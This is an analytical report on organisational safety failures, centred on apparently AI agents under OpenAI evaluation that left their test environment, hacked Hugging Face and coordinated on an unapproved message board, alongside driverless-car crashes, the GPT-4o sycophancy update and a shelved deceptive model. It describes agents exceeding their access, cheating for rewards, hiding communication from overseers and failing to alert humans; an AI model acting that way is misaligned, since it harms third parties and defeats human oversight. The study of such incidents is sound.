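In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and agents that were stuck on the test questions went looking for answers on other companies' computers. An independent review found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

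Hugging Face suffered most of the direct harm, which economists would call external harm. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code, but that the data of OpenAI's own customers was unaffected. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. The incident also delayed OpenAI's own research, but OpenAI could not have known by how much when it decided how closely to watch the tests.

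### Warnings and decisions

OpenAI published a shorter account alongside the technical report. The two documents give dates for what staff noticed and what they did about it.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unapproved message board, and internet access that the rules did not allow | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
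| 4–5 July | A shared internal service failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses they knew of |
| 7 July | The repairs were in place | OpenAI resumed the evaluations |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the evaluations, and connected the activity with Hugging Face the next day |

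The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's staff had seen the first sign of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in, and they learned of their agents' part in it about a week after it ended.

The decision of 27 June is easier to understand without hindsight, because a test of hacking ability is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking. The alert may have seemed to show only that the test was working. Downer's point about trivial faults applies here, since an alert that comes before a disaster looks, at the time, much like all the alerts that don't.

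The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. The responders had found that agents controlled part of OpenAI's infrastructure. They treated this as a security flaw in one piece of software, fixed it within two days and reported it to the software's maker. One team had seen the message board in May, and the responders of 27 June had come across it again, but the leaders in charge did not know about it or understand why it mattered. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the messages. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

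US congressman Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI that it had allowed evaluations to continue after the alerts of both 27 June and 5 July. This is slightly unfair about the second alert, because OpenAI's account implies a short pause. However, the pause lasted only as long as the repairs, and OpenAI restarted the tests before it understood what the agents had been doing.

OpenAI admits much of this. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have". Sabin (2026) says more bluntly, in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

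OpenAI's investigators also found an earlier incident that could have served as a near miss. On 26 May, agents in unrelated research had used other people's exposed login details to create a page on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July break-in, but both incidents involved Hugging Face and agents using access that nobody had granted them.

### The employees' e-mails

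One possible reason OpenAI was monitoring the tests so lightly emerged a month later, in The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the incident, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. A shorter version in Business Standard (2026), under the same title, includes the workers' claim that OpenAI then added no security protocols.

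According to the summary accompanying the article, OpenAI said it is committed to safety and acts promptly on issues people report to it. In the summarised response, OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the exchange.

The e-mails are the most direct evidence of production pressure in this case. Barkett and colleagues had to infer such pressure at AI developers from works about races, but here journalists saw messages in which staff raised a safety concern and executives cited a release date in reply. The employees had also identified a real gap in monitoring. OpenAI already used monitors that check an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the break-in.

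Two e-mails are limited evidence. The employees were worried about monitoring during tests in general and may not have had this evaluation in mind. A large company also receives many warnings, and after an accident journalists tend to look for the ones that came true. To know how OpenAI usually treated such warnings, we would also need to see the ones that executives acted on and the ones that turned out to be wrong.

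Five people told reporters that employees had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's 2022 release, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme "doing its job".

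These complaints were mostly about outsiders stealing OpenAI's secrets, which is a different problem from agents getting out. They support the claim that OpenAI often put speed first, but do not show that it did so in its decisions of June and July.

### Reading it as a normal accident

Perrow's theory accounts well for how the trouble spread. Many separate runs relied on the same internal service and credentials, so agents that should have had no contact could leave one another messages. The service also had unknown flaws. In one training run, OpenAI had accidentally given an agent a task that required files it had no permission to access, and the agent looked for a way to get them. The people who handled the outage had not seen the message board. Each of these faults was small, and OpenAI could probably have tolerated any one of them for a long time.

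One of the interactions has no close parallel in a power plant, because equipment there does not learn from the faults around it. The model that did most of the damage had been in training during the weeks when the first message board and the unapproved internet access existed. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and attempts to get round limits became more common during a training run that contributed to this model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. When staff rebuilt the service in July, they removed the messages, but the model kept any habits it had picked up. If a model has learned from a fault in its surroundings, repairing the surroundings does not remove the hazard.

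Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, which they had got by cheating. But they had read about the test online and wrongly believed that OpenAI's version also checked how they had found each answer. This mistake was another reason many kept attacking Hugging Face for days, which did nothing for their scores.

The evaluation was itself a safety measure, since OpenAI runs such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI switched off some of the models' usual protections to see what they could do. It later found that a model's tendency to tamper with infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT customers get. But with every protection in place, OpenAI would have learned less about the danger from someone who had removed them. The goal of running the test safely conflicted with the goal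 of measuring that danger, and an organisation with no interest in revenue would have faced the same choice.

Perrow's theory fits the timing of the incident less well. Tight coupling describes the days after 8 July, when the agents went from their first internet access to Hugging Face's servers in about three days, but not the six weeks before. OpenAI's staff had time to stop the runs in late May, on 27 June and again on 5 July. A reactor crew would have far less time to respond to an accident.

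Perrow's strict definition of a normal accident requires an organisation to be trying very hard to play safe. OpenAI was not obviously doing so when it restarted a hacking test two days after finding that agents had taken over part of its own network. Perrow might well have grouped the incident with *Challenger* and Fukushima, as a disaster that complexity aided but did not cause.

### Reading it as a result of competing goals

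Competing goals best explain the decisions that Perrow's theory leaves unexplained. On 27 June and again on 7 July, OpenAI carried on without first establishing that it was safe to do so, which is the reversed burden of proof that Vaughan described at NASA. OpenAI's remedy suggests that it sees the problem similarly. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

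Goals other than safety had affected the test environment long before the first alert. OpenAI writes that its controls "balanced security and utility" because some research needed software or web access. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent and to work well in groups, which makes agents more useful, but it now acknowledges that persistence can make misbehaviour worse.

Persistence mattered because many of the tasks may have had no solution. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident came from those 198. Much like the agents that Li and colleagues studied, these agents had a target that honest work could not reach. Some wrote in their reasoning that breaking into Hugging Face was unethical and refused to join in, but according to Casar, none of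 them alerted a human.

The model mainly responsible for the incident was a research prototype that only a few people at OpenAI used and that the company never meant to release. No launch date depended on its test results, so the executives' wish to release models on time cannot directly explain any haste in testing it.

Commercial pressure may be relevant even though the break-in mainly involved a prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, was taking the same tests and played a lesser part. More importantly, prototypes and products shared a test environment and depended on the same security staff. If managers put off better monitoring because of a release date, every model tested there is less closely watched, including those with no release date. A developer also competes through its research, because a prototype that works well this summer may shape what it sells next year.

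Neither argument shows that pressure was the cause. Hopkins attributes most industrial disasters to poor management, and much about this incident supports his view. An organisation in no hurry can still have vague rules about who may stop a run, and one of its teams can still fail to pass on what it saw. The e-mails make pressure a likely reason for the missing monitoring, but they do much less to explain why a message seen in May had not reached the right people by July.

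It is also uncertain how much the monitoring would have helped. OpenAI estimates that its monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. But that estimate is for the system in use in late August, after weeks spent studying the incident. The version available in early July might have done worse. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. A tool did raise the alarm on 27 June, but the run continued. Here, a rule requiring staff to stop when in doubt would probably have helped more than another alarm.

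METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, carried out the independent review. OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page report covers the agents' behaviour in detail, but the earlier warnings and the eventual detection fell outside the review period, and OpenAI is reviewing them itself.

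In late July, about a month before that report came out, METR called on developers to log such incidents and investigate the causes of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Its proposal's central questions are about the "motives" behind the agents' behaviour. An accident investigator would also want to know about the managers' motives, including what the on-call staff believed they had the authority to do, who was waiting for the test results, and what consequences anyone expected from a week's delay. Investigators could learn much of this from OpenAI's internal messages from 27 June to 7 July.

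### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

Models from developers other than OpenAI also attacked real companies during tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one case at Meta and three at Anthropic. Meta had told a model to hack into an invented company inside a test environment. The model broke into a real company instead, because that company's website used the same name. Irregular, a contractor helping to run the tests, had mistakenly given the model internet access. Anthropic traced its three cases to the same mistake by the same contractor. Irregular says it has fixed the problem and is developing new standards for testing models safely.

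One possible conclusion is that priorities make little difference. Anthropic presents itself as the developer that takes safety most seriously, but its models still broke into other companies' systems. If the same thing happens to developers with different attitudes, the cause might be their shared practice of testing powerful hacking models on computers that somebody has to configure correctly.

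The four cases are weaker evidence for that than they seem. They share one contractor's mistake, so they are closer to one case than to four. They also resemble the OpenAI incident more in outcome than in cause. Somebody wrongly left an internet connection open, which Perrow would call a component failure, an ordinary fault that a check could have caught. OpenAI's incident involved several faults and several warnings over six weeks.

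The developers' priorities are also less different than their public statements suggest. All three compete for the same customers, so comparing them cannot show how competition affects them. Rose could learn something about airlines because their profits varied from year to year. A similar study of AI developers would need to include developers, or periods, with noticeably less pressure.

Even a large effect of pressure would be hard to see from a list of incidents. Suppose a careful developer averages one such incident per 1,000 test runs and a hurried developer averages two. If each carries out 3,000 runs, the chance that both have at least one incident is about 95 percent. Seeing incidents at both companies, we might conclude that hurry made no difference, even though it had doubled the risk.

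Nobody outside the companies can calculate how often such incidents happen. METR says it has documented dozens more cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions, across all the major AI companies, but a count means little without the number of tests. Casar has asked OpenAI how many times its models have reached the internet without permission during training or evaluation, and says the company has not answered. If each developer published that figure, along with the number of runs and how closely staff watched them, outsiders could compare the companies.

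The contractor's mistake shows that a developer can put safety first internally and still depend on a supplier with its own customers and deadlines. A single error at Irregular affected both Meta and Anthropic, although they are rivals, and neither company's priorities led it to catch the error in time.

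## Investigations of driverless cars, a chatbot update and military targeting

Outsiders have investigated an earlier AI accident more fully than the Hugging Face incident. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber driverless test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a driverless car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, finished its report twenty months later.

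### Uber's test car in Tempe

Uber's driverless-car unit reportedly hoped to launch a taxi service by the end of 2018. Uber's chief executive had said in 2016 that unless the company was among the first to market, "Uber is no longer a thing", and a later chief executive was reportedly considering closing the unit. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reconstructed this background from 48 official, corporate and press documents. The unit's leaders also paid close attention to how many miles their cars had driven. The press used this figure to compare companies, although it had little to do with technical progress.

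The wish for a comfortable ride affected how the car braked. In November 2017 the unit reportedly set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride, and a few days later it removed some of the software's ability to brake in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that, at the time of the crash, the software waited one second before responding if avoiding a collision required braking harder than a set limit. The delay allowed for a false alarm or for the person at the wheel to take over, but the software gave that person no warning during it. After the delay, the software braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded a warning and slowed the car gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

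Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands.

In the autumn of 2017 Uber cut the number of safety drivers, who watched the road and took over when necessary, from two per car to one. Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had made note-taking easy enough for one person, and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also did that job, and so was responsible both for keeping the cars on the road and for deciding when to take them off it.

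The software detected Herzberg early enough to stop, but it never recognised her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her |
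| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and began the one-second wait |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside marked crossings.

The one-second wait probably mattered. When it began, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Based on the NTSB's figures for the road surface, full braking would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly. It might also have missed her, since the police calculated that she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to clear its path.

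The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the impact and looked up about a second before it. Uber had cameras facing its safety drivers but rarely checked the recordings. In the checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its rule against using phones.

The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors, and traced them to an "inadequate safety culture". It also cited Herzberg's drug impairment as she crossed and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own emergency braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

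Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. This outcome is close to the "moral crumple zone" that Maas warned about.

People can still disagree about how much commercial pressure contributed. The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention a launch date or a mileage target, and much of Macrae's evidence about motives comes from journalists' sources inside the company. Uber also had a safety reason for limiting the brakes, because a car that stops suddenly and needlessly can surprise the driver behind. But after the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, put a second person back in each car and removed the one-second wait. It reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45.

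### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a robotaxi firm that General Motors (GM) largely owned, needed the goodwill of the public and several regulators to stay in business. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. According to Fortune (2024), the car's software misclassified the second impact as a side collision, and the car began to pull over, dragging her along the road. She survived with serious injuries.

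Early news reports wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the first collision, and the company's leaders were determined to correct them. The law firm Quinn Emanuel later investigated what Cruise had told regulators, and Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with a Californian regulator. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They found that more than 100 employees knew by the next morning that the car had dragged the woman about 20 feet. Cruise's staff met officials that day, planning to show a 45-second video of the whole accident and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging.

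This decision prolonged the danger to other people, because Cruise's cars kept carrying passengers for another three weeks with software that could cause another dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October, complaining that it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had meant to reveal the dragging but had handled the matter badly. Fortune (2024) quotes the firm's criticism of "poor leadership" and an "'us versus them' mentality with regulators". A year later, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

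The lawyers could not establish which video the Department of Motor Vehicles had seen. They did not interview the regulators, and their remit did not include whether Cruise's cars were safe. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that their firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. If GM had pressed Cruise to expand faster than was safe, the lawyers would not have found out. The US road-safety regulator investigated whether the cars were careful enough around pedestrians, opening the case two weeks after the crash and closing it in January 2025 (NHTSA, 2025).

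OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that Cruise had paused its driverless service everywhere and lost its chief executive and other senior staff. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending about $10 billion on it. Cruise lost far more by protecting its reputation than it would have by admitting on the first day that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Competing goals can therefore lead an organisation to act against its own commercial interests as well as against safety.

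### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI wants people to enjoy using ChatGPT. In April 2025 this goal affected how the company trained an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and how it decided to release the update.

Late in training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users, and adjusts the model to produce higher-scoring answers. For this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour flattery because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this score and several other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

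Before its release, the update did well in automated tests and was liked by a small group of users who tried it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and tell them what they want to hear, even though its published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI had to choose between the good results from the tests and user trial and the impressions of a few expert testers, and it released the update.

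OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. It began restoring the old version on Monday.

OpenAI investigated its own GPT-4o update and admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account a few days later, it described the release as "the wrong call". This resembles the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, in which people neglect whatever their employer cannot measure, but it occurred twice. Training rewarded the model for approval, which is easy to count, and OpenAI then gave the same kind of approval more weight than its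 testers' judgement.

OpenAI promised that problems such as deception or a bad personality could block future releases, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process and published results from such tests when it released GPT-5 that August. The conflict with popularity continued. Many users protested when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

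Nobody outside OpenAI has established how much harm the update did in the few days before the company withdrew it. It is also unclear how much financial motives influenced the release. OpenAI said it had put too much trust in what users liked, but did not say who decided to release the update or whether anyone was worried about a release date.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' primary school in the town of Minab, and most of the dead were children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a United Nations mission's count of 157 deaths.

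The competing goal was tempo, the speed at which an army can find and hit targets. Armies have good reasons to want speed, because a missile launcher that survives the first day can fire on the second. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says Maven combines satellite images, radar signals and intercepted messages, and can suggest which unit should attack a target and with which weapons. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven cuts hours or days of planning to minutes. Michigan Public (2026) reports that shortly after the war began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "stupid rules of engagement" that got in the way of winning.

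Only press reports describe how this goal shaped particular decisions. Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review told Bloomberg that staffing cuts, over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and old satellite images had all contributed to the strike. Erfan (2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, an article in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, and adds that the government had gutted the office responsible for protecting civilians.

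The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off, painted in bright colours and given playgrounds. According to Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the American military with information about targets, still listed it as a military building. An analyst had written a note identifying it as a school, but The Decoder reports that the military missed the note, and describes flaws in the databases.

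A high tempo of strikes makes this kind of mistake more dangerous. Suppose one entry in every 500 on a target list is out of date. The chance of hitting at least one such target is about 4 percent on a day with 20 strikes and 86 percent on a day with 1,000. Spreading the 1,000 strikes over several months would give analysts more time to find the outdated entries, and the first mistake could prompt a check of the rest of the list.

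A preliminary military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible for the strike and had relied on outdated information. A general from outside Central Command, which ran the operation, submitted a first version of a report from the fuller investigation in April, and members of Congress say that Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent (2026). KEYT reports that a further review of all the intelligence, which analysts would normally begin immediately after such a strike, had not started by early July. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

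The main dispute is over AI's role. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Semafor's sources blame people working from old information, and the retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision.

These accounts contradict one another less than they seem to. Maven could have worked as Palantir intended and still passed an outdated entry to a commander within minutes, which illustrates Leveson and colleagues' distinction between reliability and safety. A human decision is also weak reassurance if the person making it had little time or reason to question the recommendation. But the same entry could have misled a planner using paper files, and outsiders cannot tell how much difference Maven made without the Pentagon's report. The UN mission also found grounds to believe that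 the strike was a war crime, so whether it was an accident is in dispute.

In September, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported that Central Command had tightened its procedures and was using more AI to check intelligence. Some targeting experts think that an automatic comparison with public maps could flag a building like the school. The comparison would make strikes safer only if commanders did not use the time saved to hit more targets.

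### Normal accidents and failures of management

None of these cases clearly meets both of Perrow's conditions for a normal accident in the strict sense:

| Case | Did failures combine unexpectedly? | Was the organisation trying very hard to play safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Partly | No |
| Cruise (the crash) | Yes | Unknown |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No |
| Minab | Apparently not | Not according to press accounts |

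Macrae finds both complexity and tight coupling in the Uber crash. The software misclassified Herzberg and so could not predict her path. This delayed the emergency response so long that the one-second wait used up the remaining time. But Uber could have foreseen the situation. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers often met people crossing the road away from pedestrian crossings. Uber had trained the drivers for this hazard, using motorised dummies that stepped into the road, but had not prepared its software for it.

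Of these cases, the Cruise crash most closely fits Perrow's idea of a normal accident. The driver of another car caused the first collision. The Cruise car then made the injuries worse with a manoeuvre meant to move a damaged car out of traffic, much as a newly installed safety device contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. Quinn Emanuel left the engineering to others, so its investigation cannot show whether Cruise had been careful before the crash. Cruise's inadequate disclosure to regulators was an ordinary management failure.

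OpenAI's training changes also interacted in a way that testing each change separately had not revealed. An organisation that put safety first would still have had this problem, but it would probably have given more weight to its testers' unease. The consequences were limited because OpenAI could restore the previous version.

An outdated database entry is a component failure in Perrow's terms. Somebody could have corrected it at any time in the roughly ten years before the strike. Speed mattered because it removed the last opportunities to notice the error.

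Most of this supports Hopkins, who blames poor management, but competing goals did not necessarily cause it. The link is clearest at OpenAI, which admits that it put users' approval ahead of its testers' concerns. Uber told investigators that cutting the number of safety drivers let it run more cars, but nobody has shown that its lack of a safety plan came from haste rather than inexperience. For Minab, the link rests on unnamed officials' descriptions of a document that the public has not seen.

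### Waymo, a competitor with a better record

If competition were enough to cause such failures, Waymo should have had them too. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, competed directly with Cruise. In August 2023 California allowed both firms to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. Cruise lost its permit two months later, while Waymo kept its own and expanded to more cities. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, its cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. (Waymo has had safety problems as well. In December 2025 it recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.)

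Luck could explain part of the early difference. Suppose two firms each average one very serious crash per 10 million miles, and each has driven 5 million miles. The chance that exactly one of them has had such a crash is about 48 percent. Luck is a much weaker explanation for a good record over more than 50 million miles.

Waymo's record shows that a robotaxi firm can compete without repeating what happened at Uber or Cruise, but firms in the same market may face different pressures. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, which gave it a long head start and a very rich parent. Uber's unit was behind, and people there feared it would be closed. This contrast fits Fernández Domingos and Han's tentative finding about people who fall behind, and Cohn and Wardlaw's about firms short of cash.

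It also fits the explanation that Waymo had better engineers or managers. Causation may also run the other way, since a firm that avoids a disaster keeps its permit, customers and investors, and so faces less pressure later. GM spent billions on Cruise, which complicates the financial explanation. Three firms are too few to separate these possibilities.

### Hindsight and missing comparisons

Investigators work backwards from an accident, which exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once we know it happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of little-known historical events and told some of them the outcome. Those people judged the outcome more likely than the others did, and believed they would have expected it without being told.

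The same bias can make a reasonable decision look reckless. We now know that OpenAI's testers were right to feel uneasy about the GPT-4o update. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it has not published how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. Their unease was no use as a warning if they felt it about every update, but ignoring it was a serious mistake if they felt it only in April 2025.

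A thorough investigation will also find faults unrelated to the accident. The NTSB found that Uber seldom enforced its rule on drug tests. The agency treated this as a sign of a poor safety culture, although it found no evidence that drugs had affected the safety driver. Investigators who spent twenty months at a company with no accidents would probably find neglected rules there too.

Some evidence is less affected by hindsight. A few days before the Tempe crash, a manager at Uber recommended in writing, "do not drive the cars more than is necessary", and complained that the fleet was producing more incidents than staff could review. One of them, in which a test car drove on a pavement, had reportedly waited several days for a review. Like the e-mails at OpenAI, this warning was written before anyone knew the outcome. Investigators can also compare a company with its competitors at the time.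 Macrae cites a report that Uber's staff could not ground the fleet over a safety concern, although other developers of driverless cars considered it standard practice to let staff do so.

Such comparisons are rare, and without them, the presence of a competing goal is only weak evidence that it contributed to an accident. Suppose nine in ten organisations that build or run AI are under pressure from a deadline, a sales target or something similar. If pressure had no effect on accidents, the chance of finding it in all four of these cases would still be about 66 percent. Researchers are also more likely to write about an accident if somebody has already found a competing goal behind it.

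A better test would start from decisions instead of accidents. Researchers could compare crashes per mile between all the driverless-car firms that cut their safety drivers from two per car to one and those that did not. They could also compare the outcomes of chatbot updates that companies released over their testers' objections with those of other updates. Companies already hold most of these records, but they have little reason to publish the decisions that ended well.

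## When safety prevailed, and measures meant to protect it

AI developers sometimes give up speed or money for safety. After the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, OpenAI delayed some of its training, and in September it shelved a model it was about to release. Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. To judge whether safety prevailed in these cases, we need to know what each company gave up and whether another goal would have led it to the same choice.

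### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back. The model had also become more persistent, and OpenAI's managers had a recent example of where persistence could lead from its agents' behaviour at Hugging Face.

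Shelving the model probably cost OpenAI a moderate amount. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so if the shelved model would have raised revenue by 5 percent, a month's delay would have cost about $110 million. It would have cost more if customers had left for a rival and stayed there.

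The losses from pausing training are harder to estimate, because the pauses delay products that nobody outside the company has seen. In mid-August OpenAI still had many research jobs on hold while it moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. It paused training of its most advanced models again in September, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. OpenAI later wrote that this second pause came "at a real competitive cost", but *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) gives no figure. In November OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

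The August pause came at a difficult time for OpenAI's business. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news service, reported that investors were disappointed with the company's growth. Its quarterly operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and Anthropic's revenue was now well ahead of its own. A company in that position has good reason to keep training, so the pause is some evidence that OpenAI took safety seriously. It is not strong evidence, though, because Sam Altman said that the pause would affect later releases and that new models were still coming soon. Any lost revenue would therefore come later, which would have made the pause easier to accept.

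Other goals favoured caution too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that several senior safety staff had recently left, and that Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom argued more researchers would go without a pause. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. It announced the GPT-6.1 Astra decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Computing power was also short, and a company that can't serve all its customers loses less by training more slowly. In September, when Altman raised with staff the idea of a joint pause, OpenAI had just stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

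A model that deceives its users and exceeds its permissions is also a bad product. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's in London, found it peculiar that anyone debated OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). OpenAI therefore probably had commercial as well as safety reasons to halt it. The August pause is better evidence that safety took priority over commercial interests, because customers gain little directly from stricter controls inside a laboratory.

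### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems.

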